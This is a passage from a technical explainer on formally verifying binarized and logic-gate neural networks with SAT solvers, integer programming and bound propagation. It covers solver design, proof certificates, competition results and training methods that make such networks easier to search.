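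A learned clause that contains m of the n input bits rules out 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ inputs. For an image of 784 binary pixels, a clause containing ten of them excludes 2⁷⁷⁴ images, and the solver never has to run the network on them. A clause can also contain hidden neurons, and then it excludes every input that produces the unwanted combination of hidden values. Every learned clause follows from the formula, so adding it never removes a solution.

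Each extra variable in a clause halves the number of assignments it excludes. If conflicts typically involve hundreds of variables, the solver learns long clauses that each exclude only a small fraction of the assignments, which is one reason a search can take so long.

The order of the guesses also affects how long the search takes. Solvers usually start with variables that appeared in recent conflicts. When a solver returns to a variable, it often tries the variable's previous value first. Jia and Rinard found that their solver was faster on binarized networks when it picked the value at random instead.

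### Two counters for each neuron

The solver doesn't need to see a neuron as a set of clauses. Any kind of constraint will do, as long as the solver can work out forced values from it and give the reason for each one. Yang, Tan and colleagues, in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, describe a method that keeps two counters for each neuron. One counter, t, is the number of the neuron's terms that are already 1. The other, u, is the number that are still undecided. If the neuron outputs 1 when at least k terms are 1, six rules cover every case:

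| Output bit | Counters | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undecided | t ≥ k | The output is 1 |
| Undecided | t + u < k | The output is 0 |
| 1 | t + u = k | Every undecided term is 1 |
| 1 | t + u < k | Conflict |
| 0 | t = k − 1 | Every undecided term is 0 |
| 0 | t ≥ k | Conflict |

In the example, two constraints of the form "at least 2 of 3" replace the six clauses. One represents the neuron, and its output bit is 0. The other represents the limit on flipped bits, and its output bit is 1 because the limit must hold. After the guess x₁ = 1, both constraints have t = 1 and u = 2. For the neuron, t = k − 1, so x₂ and x₃ must be 0. The other constraint then has t + u = 1, which is less than k = 2, so the solver reaches the same contradiction as before.

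The reduction is much larger for the neuron with 784 inputs and a bound of 392. A sequential counter needed about 1.2 million clauses for this neuron, but the solver instead stores a list of 784 terms and two numbers. When a pixel gets a value, the solver updates the two numbers, whereas with clauses it may have to work through a long series of helper variables.

The solver still learns ordinary clauses. When it needs to explain why a neuron's output had to be 1, it writes a clause that forbids k particular terms from all being 1 while the output is 0. This way, it writes only the clauses that the search uses. Jia and Rinard's solver includes every term that is 1 at the time in such a clause. Yang and colleagues include exactly k of them, and the shorter clause excludes more assignments.

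A solver that handles the constraints directly has no helper variables to record partial totals, so it can't learn clauses about those totals. This is a disadvantage in principle, but in Jia and Rinard's tests, handling the constraints directly was faster in every case. It reduced mean solving time by a factor of between 1.35 and about 5,100 compared with other solvers.

### The first results, with millions of clauses

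Narodytska and colleagues did not have this shortcut in 2018. Their network had four hidden layers, one with 200 neurons and three with 100. On average, its formulas had 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the largest had 12 million clauses. They trained the network separately on ordinary handwritten digits (95.7% accuracy), rotated digits (71%) and digits on photographic backgrounds (70%).

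They ran the five-minute test on 200 images from each dataset, again allowing changes of up to ε grey levels per pixel. To save time, the solver first changed only the half of the pixels that mattered most to the output, then searched over all pixels if it found no harmful input. The table shows how many of the 200 queries the plain SAT method settled, either by finding a harmful input or by proving there is none.

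| Images | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary digits | 180 (90%) | 187 (94%) | 191 (96%) |
| Rotated digits | 179 (90%) | 193 (97%) | 196 (98%) |
| Digits on photographs | 191 (96%) | 107 (54%) | 104 (52%) |

On the first two datasets, the solver did better as ε grew, even though it had a larger region to search. The likely reason is that larger changes create more harmful inputs, and the solver only has to find one. The digits on photographs were the hardest to perturb. For many of those queries at ε = 3 and above, harmful inputs seem to have been too rare to find quickly, and the region too large for a quick proof that there were none.

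Narodytska and colleagues also tried splitting the formula after the first hidden layer. One part of the search generates a pattern of first-layer outputs that some allowed image can produce. The other part checks whether the remaining layers can turn this pattern into a misclassification. If they can't, the solver finds which bits of the pattern were enough to rule out an error and excludes every pattern that shares them. This resembles clause learning, but works on a whole layer at a time. At ε = 1, the split search solved 197 of the rotated digits in an average of 13.5 seconds, compared with 179 in 57.4 seconds for the plain method. On ordinary digits, it was also faster on the queries it solved, but it solved only 171, compared with 180 for the plain method.

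### MiniSatCS

Jia and Rinard adapted the established solver MiniSat to handle reified cardinality constraints directly. They compared their version, MiniSatCS, with several other solvers on 40 images per network, allowing up to one hour per image. Their larger network had four convolutional (shared-weight) layers and three ordinary ones.

On a digit classifier of this size, MiniSatCS took 0.66 seconds on average, and plain MiniSat took 226 seconds with a sequential-counter encoding. On a classifier of small colour photographs, the times were 1.4 and 168 seconds. Since the two programs are otherwise nearly the same, most of the difference probably comes from MiniSatCS handling constraints directly. RoundingSat, a solver that works with linear inequalities over bits, took 34 seconds on the digits and 19 on the photographs. The general-purpose solver Z3 took 147 seconds on the digits and timed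 out on 92% of the photographs.

The better solver relied on networks that Jia and Rinard had trained to be easy to search, partly by keeping the bounds k low. On a digit network of the same size without the low bounds, MiniSatCS reached the one-hour limit for 70% of the images.

They also compared their whole system with exact verification of real-valued networks with the same layers, taking the real-valued figures from a 2019 paper by Xiao and colleagues. "Proved robust" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no harmful input exists within the limit. Each cell gives the result for the binarized network first and the real-valued one second.

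| Task and largest change per pixel | Seconds per image | Accuracy | Proved robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, 0.1, larger network | 0.11 / 157 | 97.5% / 98.9% | 91.7% / 95.6% |
| Digits, 0.3, larger network | 0.12 / 204 | 96.4% / 97.5% | 77.6% / 59.6% |
| Photographs, 2/255, smaller network | 0.027 / 66 | 46.6% / 61.1% | 26.1% / 45.9% |
| Photographs, 8/255, smaller network | 0.033 / 61 | 37.8% / 40.5% | 18.9% / 20.3% |

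In all eight comparisons, the binarized networks were between 338 and 2,441 times faster to verify. Different hardware may explain some of this, because Jia and Rinard did not rerun the older experiments, but it could hardly explain a factor of several hundred.

The loss in accuracy varied a lot. On the photographs with the smaller change, the binarized network was right less than half the time, and the verifier proved barely half as many images robust as it did for the real-valued network. Binarized networks had a clear lead in the "proved robust" column only on digits with a change of 0.3. That lead is partly due to timeouts, since the verifier for the real-valued network left 24% of the images undecided, and some of those may have been robust.

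For the smaller digit network with changes of up to 0.1, writing the formula took 0.0158 seconds per image and solving it took 0.0004 seconds, so the solver can't have done much searching. When Jia and Rinard tested the same network with changes of up to 0.3, the mean solving time rose to 0.07 seconds, and the solver failed to finish within two minutes on about one image in 10,000.

They also tried a more complicated query, on a pair of networks that rejects any input the two classify differently. A harmful input must therefore make both networks choose the same wrong class. With changes of up to 0.3, such an input existed for 17.2% of the test digits, compared with 33.6% and 22.4% for the two networks alone. The solver took 0.003 seconds on average. The extra condition is simple to write in logic, whereas a gradient attack would need a way to push both networks towards the same mistake.

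### Proofs that another program can check

MiniSatCS cannot produce a certificate because the usual proof formats for SAT solvers only allow clauses. A user who gets the answer UNSAT has to trust the program. To fix this, Yang and colleagues added native support for neurons to an existing solver, CryptoMiniSat, and extended its proof format and proof checker to match.

They tested the resulting solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, on 960 robustness queries from Baluta and colleagues' benchmark, which uses small networks that classify handwritten digits. A harmful input existed for 835 of the queries. The other 125 were UNSAT and needed a proof that no harmful input existed. Each solver had 500 seconds per query and had to write a certificate as it ran.

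| Solver and checker | Solved | Solved and certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CaDiCaL with cake_lpr | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat with VeriPB | 123 | 67 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN with cake_xlrup-BNN | 125 | 124 |

CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver for formulas made of clauses, failed to solve 48 of the queries. RoundingSat solved nearly all of them, but its checker, VeriPB, could verify only 67 of the proofs in time. On the queries that both finished, solving and checking with the new tools was 9 times faster than with CaDiCaL and its checker, and 18 times faster than with RoundingSat and VeriPB.

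The important advance in Yang and colleagues' solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, is that it produces proofs, so its UNSAT verdicts can be checked instead of taken on trust. Its speed gain over MiniSatCS was modest. When neither solver had to produce proofs, both solved all 960 queries. CryptoMiniSat-BNN was about twice as fast on average and needed at most 75 seconds for any query, while MiniSatCS needed up to 309.

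A certificate lists the original constraints and then the clauses that the solver derived from them, each with a hint about where it came from. For the query about the input 111, it could look like this:

| Step | Clause | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ | The neuron, with output 0 |
| 2 | ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ | The neuron, with output 0 |
| 3 | x₂ ∨ x₃ | The limit on flipped bits |
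| 4 | ¬x₁ | Steps 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | x₁ ∨ x₂ | The limit on flipped bits |
| 6 | x₁ ∨ x₃ | The limit on flipped bits |
| 7 | ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ | The neuron, with output 0 |
| 8 | Empty clause | Steps 4, 5, 6 and 7 |

To check a step, the checker assumes that the new clause is false and looks for a contradiction. For step 1, it assumes that x₁ and x₂ are both 1. The neuron then has two terms equal to 1, which would make its output 1, but the output is 0, so the checker accepts the clause. The certificate ends with the empty clause, which has no variables and can never be true, so a formula that implies it has no solution.

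The checker never has to guess, so it can be much simpler than the solver. Yang and colleagues also proved that their checker is correct, down to its machine code. But they had to switch off two of the solver's techniques for simplifying formulas, because the proof format could not record those steps.

The certificate only covers the formula. If the program that writes the formula contains an error, such as rounding a neuron's bound the wrong way or breaking ties between classes differently from the real network, the checker will still accept a correct proof about a formula that doesn't match that network.

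### A bug that the certificates exposed

The bug that Yang and colleagues found in their own solver involved neurons that output 0, meaning fewer than k of the n terms are 1. The solver stores this condition as "at least n − k + 1 of the negated terms are 1" so the same code can handle outputs of 0 and 1. It negated the terms correctly but did not update the lists that determine whether a new value makes a term true or false.

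In the example, the neuron with output 0 becomes "at least 2 of ¬x₁, ¬x₂ and ¬x₃ are 1". Setting x₁ = 1 makes ¬x₁ false, but with the outdated list the solver could count it as true. The counters and any values the solver derived from them would then be wrong.

Yang and colleagues write that ordinary testing would not easily have caught this bug. They noticed it when they ran the benchmark through the certification tools.

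### Integer programming

One can also write the search as an *integer program*, which maximizes a quantity subject to linear inequalities, with some variables limited to whole numbers. Here the quantity is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. If its maximum over the region is zero or less, the region contains no harmful input.

The solver first lets the bits take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier and gives an upper limit on the true maximum. If that limit is zero or less, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the solver picks a bit, sets it to 0 in one case and 1 in the other, and repeats the process for each case.

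The trouble is that fractional neurons can behave very differently from real ones. Take a neuron with 100 terms that outputs v = 1 when at least 50 of them are 1. To force v to be 1 in that case, a standard formulation uses the inequality

(number of terms equal to 1) ≤ 49 + 51v

If exactly 50 terms are 1, the real neuron outputs 1. But the inequality only requires v to be at least 1/51, or about 0.02, so v can be close to 0 when it should be 1. Over several layers, this slack makes the upper limit very loose, so the solver has to check a great many cases.

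Earlier methods solved a separate integer program for each wrong class, which for digits means nine programs per image. Kim and Luedtke (2025) combined them into one in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*. They also searched the network layer by layer for neurons whose output is constant over the input region and for pairs of neurons that can never have a particular combination of outputs. If two neurons can never both be 1, for example, they add the inequality vᵢ + vⱼ ≤ 1. This is equivalent to the clause (¬vᵢ ∨ ¬vⱼ), so the method gives the integer program some of the facts that a SAT solver might learn from conflicts.

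They tested nine digit classifiers with two to four hidden layers. The smallest had two layers of 100 neurons, and the largest had layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100. For each network, they took ten images and looked for the largest change they could prove harmless within an hour. They measured a change by adding up the differences over all pixels, so turning one pixel from black to white counts as 1.

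On the smallest network, every method averaged 7.23, where 1 equals one pixel turned from black to white. On the largest, the older method with nine programs averaged 0.64, the single program 2.17, and the full method 3.88. The full method solved 431 of 445 queries, and the single program alone solved 376. The typical time (a geometric mean) fell from 212 to 25 seconds, and the typical number of cases the solver considered fell from about 9,200 to seven. An earlier technique for tightening the inequalities of individual neurons made the search slightly slower.

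It is hard to tell how this compares with the best SAT solvers, because Kim and Luedtke's main experiments compare integer-programming methods with each other. Narodytska and colleagues ran both approaches on the same queries, and integer programming solved far fewer, for example 130 ordinary digits at ε = 1 against 180 for plain SAT. But they used the older, simpler integer-programming formulation. Jia and Rinard report much shorter times than Kim and Luedtke, but they trained their networks to be easy to verify and measured input changes differently.

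Integer programming at least allows more definitions of a small change. Kim and Luedtke could limit the largest change to any pixel, the sum of the changes, or the sum of their squares, with few alterations to the program. But they used the commercial solver Gurobi, which works in floating-point arithmetic, so their proofs don't have the same protection against rounding errors as a SAT proof about bits.

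### Bound propagation and the verification competition

Most work on verifying neural networks concerns ordinary real-valued networks, and the main tools for these use bound propagation, which computes a range of possible values for each neuron. When the ranges are too wide to settle a query, the tool splits the input region or considers a neuron's two states separately, and computes tighter ranges for each part. With enough splitting, this method can be complete for common types of network.

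These tools compete every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that seven tools took part in the final ranking, on 16 regular sets of queries and nine additional ones. α,β-CROWN, which propagates linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits the problem when necessary, won. PyRAT, which also works with ranges of values, came third.

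NeuralSAT, in second place, uses clause learning. Its Boolean variables represent each neuron's state, and a separate component uses bounds to check whether a combination of states is possible. If a combination is impossible, the tool adds a clause that excludes it. So clause learning is also competitive on ordinary networks, even though their values are not bits.

Researchers continue to use ideas from each approach to improve the other. Davis and colleagues (2026) study *lookahead*, in which a verifier tries several possible splits before choosing one. The trials also produce facts that the verifier can reuse, much like learned clauses. Adding lookahead made the verifiers α,β-CROWN and Marabou consistently faster.

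Bound propagation can handle much larger networks than a SAT solver can. Some of the 2025 queries were about VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, while the largest network in Baluta and colleagues' benchmark had about 51,000.

In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so if two tools disagree, they ask for the harmful input and run the network on it. If the input is indeed harmful, the tool that declared the region safe loses points. A false claim of safety can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds a harmful input.

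For some tools and queries, the network output that the tool reported for a harmful input was missing or did not match what the organisers got when they ran the network themselves. The organisers therefore ignored the reported outputs and judged only the inputs.

Checking a certificate would reveal a false claim of safety even when no other tool finds a harmful input. However, in 2025 Yang and colleagues knew of no fully verified proof checker for the verifiers of ordinary networks.

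## Training networks that solvers can search

The way a network is trained can greatly change how long it takes to search, even when the layers are the same and the accuracy is almost the same. Jia and Rinard trained a small digit classifier twice, using different methods to set some of its weights to zero. On 40 test images, their solver MiniSatCS averaged 756 seconds per image for one version and 0.002 seconds for the other. The two versions classified 97.59% and 97.35% of the test digits correctly.

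### Fewer weights and fewer undecided neurons

*In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examines which features of a BNN slow a solver down. One is density, because if every weight is +1 or −1, every neuron counts all of its inputs, and long counts make large formulas.

The solver also often can't deduce anything from a neuron's constraint. Suppose a neuron outputs v = 1 exactly when at least two of ¬x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are 1, and the solver has guessed x₁ = 1. If v is already fixed at 1, then x₂ must be 0 and x₃ must be 1. But if v is undecided, x₂ and x₃ can still take any values, so the solver has to keep guessing and may make many guesses before it reaches a conflict it can learn from.

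To reduce density, they allow weights to become zero during training. They replace each real-valued weight w with sign(w) if |w| ≥ T and with 0 otherwise, instead of rounding every weight to +1 or −1. They set the threshold T to 0.03 or 0.04, depending on the dataset.

To reduce the number of undecided neurons, they adapted a method that Xiao and colleagues developed for real-valued networks. During training, they computed a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each neuron's total over the allowed inputs. If l and u have the same sign, the neuron's output is constant, and a fixed bit can replace its constraint. They therefore added the term −tanh(1 + l·u), which is low when l and u have the same sign, to the training loss. On average, this term fixed about 40% of the neurons.

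They tested both changes on a network with four hidden layers and 623,000 weights, several times larger than the networks in earlier work. Each cell shows the accuracy and the number of non-zero weights.

| Training | Digits | Clothing | Digits on photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary BNN | 96.5% (623,000) | 82.1% (623,000) | 74.3% (623,000) |
| With zero weights | 96.4% (32,000) | 84.1% (37,000) | 78.2% (41,000) |
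| With zero weights and fixed neurons | 95.9% (32,000) | 83.2% (37,000) | 78.3% (38,000) |

About 95% of the weights were unnecessary, and on two of the three datasets the network was more accurate without them. The ordinary BNN was practically impossible to search, mostly because the program that wrote the formula ran out of memory. With those weights set to zero, the solver finished at least 95% of the queries within 100 seconds in all but one setting. Fixing neurons made the solver another three to six times faster. Both changes also helped an integer-programming solver.

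Fixing neurons made the search easier, which helps in measuring robustness, but it sometimes made the network less robust. In one pair of digit networks, the solver found a harmful change of at most five grey levels for 13 of 100 images before the neurons were fixed and for 43 afterwards.

### Spreading the zeros across layers

A single threshold tends to leave convolutional layers dense, and Jia and Rinard found that this density matters a great deal. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so each non-zero weight adds a term to many constraints.

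In the small digit network, the first layer has 256 weights and applies them at 14 × 14 positions, so each weight appears in the constraints of 196 neurons. The third layer connects every input to every neuron, so each of its weights appears only once, but it holds about 94% of all the weights. A network can therefore have a high overall share of zero weights while the layers that produce most of the formula are dense.

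Their alternative, BinMask, trains a second number M for every weight W and uses

binary weight = sign(W) · (sign(M) + 1) / 2

The fraction is 1 when M is at least zero and 0 when M is negative, so M determines whether the weight exists and W determines its sign. Every M starts positive, so the network is dense at first. A constant pull towards zero then removes weights that contribute little to accuracy. The remaining weights can still change sign, and there is no threshold to choose.

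The table compares the share of zero weights in each layer. The last column is a rough count of the terms in the resulting constraints, calculated from the layer sizes, ignoring image borders.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Whole network | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 16% | 40% | 84% | 36% | 81% | 309,000 |
| BinMask | 91% | 90% | 83% | 92% | 84% | 71,000 |

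The number of terms falls about fourfold, while the mean solving time falls from 756 to 0.002 seconds. Solving time can therefore grow much faster than formula size.

Still, the means exaggerate the gain for a typical image. With the threshold method, six of the 40 images reached the one-hour limit, and they account for 540 seconds of the 756-second mean. The true mean is higher, since the solver never finished those six. The threshold method's median was 4.3 seconds, so BinMask was about 2,000 times faster on a typical image, compared with several hundred thousand times faster by the mean. On a colour-photograph classifier of the same design, the mean time fell from 0.267 to 0.003 seconds, and accuracy rose from 54.78% to 55.22%.

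### Keeping the bounds low

On the larger digit network, BinMask alone didn't help. MiniSatCS reached the one-hour limit on 70% of the images with BinMask and on 68% with the threshold method. The neurons in both networks had high bounds, averaging 119 and 115.

The bound here is the number b in "at most b of these terms are 1". Any neuron can be written this way, because "at least k of n terms are 1" means the same as "at most n − k of the negated terms are 1". To lower the bounds, Jia and Rinard add a penalty to the training loss for each neuron:

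L = η · max(b − τ, 0)

They call this *cardinality bound decay*. The parameter η sets the penalty's strength. They chose τ = 5, so bounds of five or less are not penalized.

Low bounds should help for three reasons. First, a sequential counter needs about n · b helper variables, so a lower bound makes the formula smaller. Second, the solver can determine a neuron's output sooner. If b = 148, it must find 149 terms equal to 1 to show that the condition fails, but if b = 3, four are enough. Third, a neuron with a low bound is more predictable. If 20 terms are independent coin flips, at most ten of them are 1 about 59% of the time, but at most five are 1 only about 2% of the time.

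The next table shows the effect on the larger networks. Jia and Rinard trained all of them with *adversarial training*, which uses images altered to cause errors. They allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel for digits and 8/255 for photographs. Times are means over 40 images, and accuracy is on unaltered images.

| Penalty η | Digits: mean bound | Seconds | Accuracy | Photographs: mean bound | Seconds | Accuracy |
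| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 148.3 | 2,443 | 98.88% | 123.8 | 206 | 53.91% |
| 0.00001 | 4.3 | 32.8 | 97.37% | 3.1 | 0.010 | 40.80% |
| 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.009 | 96.97% | 2.7 | 0.009 | 38.75% |
| 0.0005 | 2.7 | 0.005 | 96.26% | 2.1 | 0.009 | 35.17% |

On digits, the strongest penalty cut the mean search time from 2,443 to 0.005 seconds and lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The actual speedup is larger, because 65% of the searches without the penalty reached the one-hour limit.

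On photographs, the same penalty led to a loss of almost 19 points, most of which was unnecessary for typical speed. Even without a penalty, the median time was only 0.052 seconds, and two images that reached the limit account for 180 of the 206 seconds that went into the mean. The weakest penalty brought the mean down to 0.010 seconds. Strengthening it lost another 5.6 points and reduced the mean by only about a thousandth of a second.

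The penalty reduced accuracy on photographs but also made the networks somewhat more robust. Under a strong gradient attack, the network trained without the penalty classified 15.32% of the photographs correctly, compared with 27.06% for the weakest penalty and 24.69% for the strongest. Jia and Rinard suggest that the penalty limits what the network can represent, which makes it less accurate but also harder to attack. On digits, accuracy under attack fell slightly, from 89.23% to 87.82%.

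Without adversarial training, the penalty did less harm to accuracy, which fell from 67.46% to 63.18% on photographs. The mean solving time fell from 300 to 1.4 seconds, but the solver could not prove the network robust on any of the 40 photographs.

A few neurons with high bounds can make a network slow to search even when its average bound is low. Jia and Rinard also applied the penalty to a digit network with thresholded weights. Its average bound was 4.3, close to the 3.8 of the matching BinMask network, but its highest bound was 146, compared with 22 for BinMask. MiniSatCS averaged 886 seconds on the thresholded network and 0.66 seconds on the BinMask network.

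Adversarial training also speeds up the search. When Jia and Rinard allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, MiniSatCS averaged 0.071 seconds on a small digit classifier trained against changes of 0.1, and 0.0006 seconds on one trained against changes of 0.3. One plausible reason is that a robust network's outputs depend less on small input changes, so the solver can learn simpler clauses.

Fast searches can also improve training. In the last ten passes over the training photographs, Jia and Rinard used the solver to find harmful inputs for images on which the gradient attack had failed, and trained the network on those inputs too. The share of photographs proved robust rose from 20.08% to 22.55%, and ordinary accuracy barely changed.

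### Learning the gates directly

Each unit in a *logic gate network* is a two-input logic gate with no weights, and training chooses which gate. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) wires the gates randomly and keeps the wiring fixed.

Two input bits have four possible combinations, and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. Gradient-based training requires quantities that change smoothly, so each gate is given a version that accepts any values between 0 and 1. For inputs a and b, AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR ("exactly one is 1") becomes a + b − 2ab. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, these give 0.72, 0.98 and 0.26. When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the formulas give the same outputs as the ordinary gates.

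Each unit then has 16 trainable numbers w₀ to w₁₅, one for each gate. A softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to 1, and the unit outputs the weighted average of all 16 gates:

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ), output = Σᵢ pᵢ · fᵢ(a, b)

Training adjusts the shares, and most units end up with nearly all their weight on one gate. After training, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest share. On digit recognition, Petersen and colleagues report that dropping the other gates changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

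Keeping only the gate with the largest share can still give a unit the wrong gate. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives the example of a unit with a share of 0.4 on "copy a", 0.3 on "copy b" and 0.3 on OR. The unit outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. These outputs are closest to OR, but "copy a" has the largest share, so the fixed gate outputs 0 for 01, where OR would output 1. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tries to reduce such differences between the trained unit and its fixed gate by adding randomness to the choice of gates during training.

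These errors affect accuracy but not the validity of a later proof, because the solver searches the same fixed circuit that people run. Translating the circuit into clauses is trivial. A two-input gate needs at most four clauses, one for each combination of inputs, so a network of 900 gates needs at most 3,600, plus the clauses for its output.

The output still requires counting, because the last layer has a group of bits for each class and the network predicts the class whose group contains the most 1s.

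### Robustness and fairness over all pairs of inputs

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, used logic gate networks for global queries about whether two similar inputs can ever be classified differently. Without a further condition, they almost always can. For example, if a prediction depends on a person's age at all, it must change between some pair of neighbouring ages.

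They therefore only forbid a change of class when the network is confident about the first input. Confidence is the number of 1s in the winning class's group, divided by the number of 1s in all groups. For a threshold κ, the property is

for all x and x′: if x and x′ are similar and conf(x) > κ, then f(x) = f(x′)

For *global robustness*, two records are similar if their categories are identical and each numerical feature differs by at most ε steps. For *global fairness*, they are similar if they differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender or ethnicity.

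The formula combines two copies of the circuit with the similarity condition, the confidence condition and the requirement that the classes differ. Further clauses exclude impossible records, such as one that puts a person in two categories of the same feature. Sorting networks put the 1s in each output group first, so the solver can compare the groups bit by bit.

Kresse and colleagues trained networks on five tabular tasks.

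| Task | What it predicts | Records | Features (numerical) | Classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | Credit risk | 1,000 | 16 (4) | 2 |
| Adult | Income | 46,033 | 7 (3) | 2 |
| Law School | Passing the bar exam | 21,982 | 9 (4) | 2 |
| COMPAS | Risk of reoffending | 60,798 | 8 (1) | 3 |
| Adult, five classes | Income bracket | 195,665 | 7 (3) | 5 |

Five networks were trained for each task and size, and each network had three layers of between 50 and 300 gates. A binary search then found the lowest safe threshold κ to within 0.05, with one query to the SAT solver Kissat at each step. The time limit was eight hours.

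For fairness by gender and ethnicity, the searches finished for every network on four of the tasks. On German Credit, they finished reliably only for networks with up to 100 gates per layer. With gender as the sensitive attribute, the search finished for only one network with 150 gates per layer and for none of the larger ones. Even a small circuit of about 450 gates could be too hard to search completely.

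The likely reason is input size. German Credit has the most features, even though Kresse and colleagues divided its numerical features into only five steps instead of up to 20. They say the causes need more study.

On Adult, enlarging only the output layer increased solving time substantially, while enlarging only the earlier layers had little effect. A larger output layer makes the sorting networks larger, but it also allows more distinct confidence values. Enlarging the output layer also improved accuracy more, to 83.4%, compared with 82.6% when the extra gates went into the earlier layers.

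Solving times also rose as κ approached the border between satisfiable and unsatisfiable. This fits Cheng and colleagues' guess about their digit network, and the evidence here comes from more than a handful of runs.

A proof that a network is robust above a confidence threshold is useless if no valid record reaches that threshold. This happened when Kresse and colleagues allowed numerical features in the Adult dataset to differ by four or five steps. They checked for this problem by searching for a record that reaches the threshold, and they found one for every fairness threshold they report.

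Most of these circuits were at least as accurate as the small conventional networks that earlier work had verified on the same tasks. Solving times are harder to compare because Kresse and colleagues could not reproduce the times reported for the closest conventional method.

### Filters small enough to tabulate

In *Truth Table Net*, Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues (2024) keep real-valued weights inside each filter but limit it to 16 input bits and one output bit. After training, they run each filter on all of its possible inputs, at most 65,536, and store the results in a table. The table replaces the filter, so rounding errors in the original arithmetic no longer matter.

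One example filter has four input bits and 20 weights. Its truth table has 16 rows, and the output is 1 only for the input 0001, so the filter is equivalent to ¬x₀ ∧ ¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ x₃. For filters with up to 12 input bits, a standard algorithm can find the smallest CNF for the table.

They compared Truth Table Nets that use nine-bit filters to Jia and Rinard's larger BNNs. Each cell gives the Truth Table Net result first and the BNN result second.

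| Task and largest change per pixel | Accuracy | Proved robust | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, 0.1 | 98.33% / 97.46% | 95.12% / 91.68% | 0.012 / 0.112 |
| Digits, 0.3 | 97.43% / 96.36% | 66.24% / 77.59% | 0.065 / 0.118 |
| Photographs, 2/255 | 49.23% / 47.35% | 32.32% / 30.49% | 0.060 / 0.175 |
| Photographs, 8/255 | 31.13% / 35.00% | 21.08% / 22.55% | 0.040 / 0.178 |

Truth Table Net did better for small changes, but fewer images were proved robust to large ones. It also worked well with general-purpose solvers, whereas the BNNs needed a specialized solver to be this fast.

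Benamira and colleagues also trained far more accurate versions. One classified 84.63% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and another reached 41.6% on ImageNet, a much harder set. Both use ordinary floating-point arithmetic in the first layer, and the team verified neither. The circuit for the CIFAR-10 version has about 1.2 billion gates.

### Can a searchable network stay accurate?

On digits and small tables, the answer seems to be yes. The cost is a few percentage points at most, and sometimes nothing.

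The networks that solvers have searched classify only about 31% to 69% of colour photographs correctly. One-bit values explain little of this low accuracy, since Courbariaux and colleagues' much larger BNN reached about 90% in 2016. Jia and Rinard's larger network reached only 67% to 69% even before they lowered its bounds or trained it to resist attacks, so much of the gap is probably due to size. Adversarial training then lowered the BinMask version's accuracy by about 14 points, and the penalty on bounds lowered it by another 13 to 19. Real-valued networks built for exact verification also lose much of their accuracy when trained for robustness. Those trained against changes of 8/255 reached only 40% to 43%.

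Larger logic gate networks can be much more accurate. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) reached 86.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 61 million gates, almost 68,000 times as many as the largest circuits Kresse and colleagues verified. Given the failures on German Credit, there is little reason to expect the same pair queries to work at that scale, although a local query on a large circuit could be easier.

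Making better use of each gate looks more promising for verification. *LILogic Net* (2025) learns the wiring as well as the gates. With three layers of 2,000 gates, it classified about 97.8% of digits correctly, compared with 93.7% for fixed wiring. A circuit of 6,000 gates is fairly close to the sizes that solvers have handled. On CIFAR-10, however, LILogic Net's accuracy was only about 61%.

Adding gates also has limits. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, found that accuracy levelled off as they widened their networks, because many of the added groups of gates computed nearly the same thing. They raised accuracy by making the choice of group depend on the input, but still reached only 70.28% on CIFAR-10 and 13.35% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 kinds of object. Adding layers didn't help. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural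 Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) reports that the approach has been extended to recurrent networks and time series. But Park and colleagues write that logic gate networks are still less accurate than mature designs, and that scaling them to the size of large language models remains difficult.

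## Listing every harmful input and every trigger pattern

A SAT solver can, in principle, find every harmful input. After it finds one, we add a clause that rules out that input and run the solver again. We repeat this until the solver returns UNSAT, which means the list is complete. However, there may be far too many harmful inputs to write down.

### Blocking what the solver has already found

Suppose the solver's first solution to the toy formula F is 110. The clause (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) is false for 110 and true for the other seven inputs, so adding it to F as a *blocking clause* removes only that solution. Three more rounds give 001, 010 and 011, and the fifth run returns UNSAT. For a network, the blocking clause only has to include input bits, since these determine the output. The solver can keep the clauses it learned in earlier rounds, because they still follow from the longer formula.

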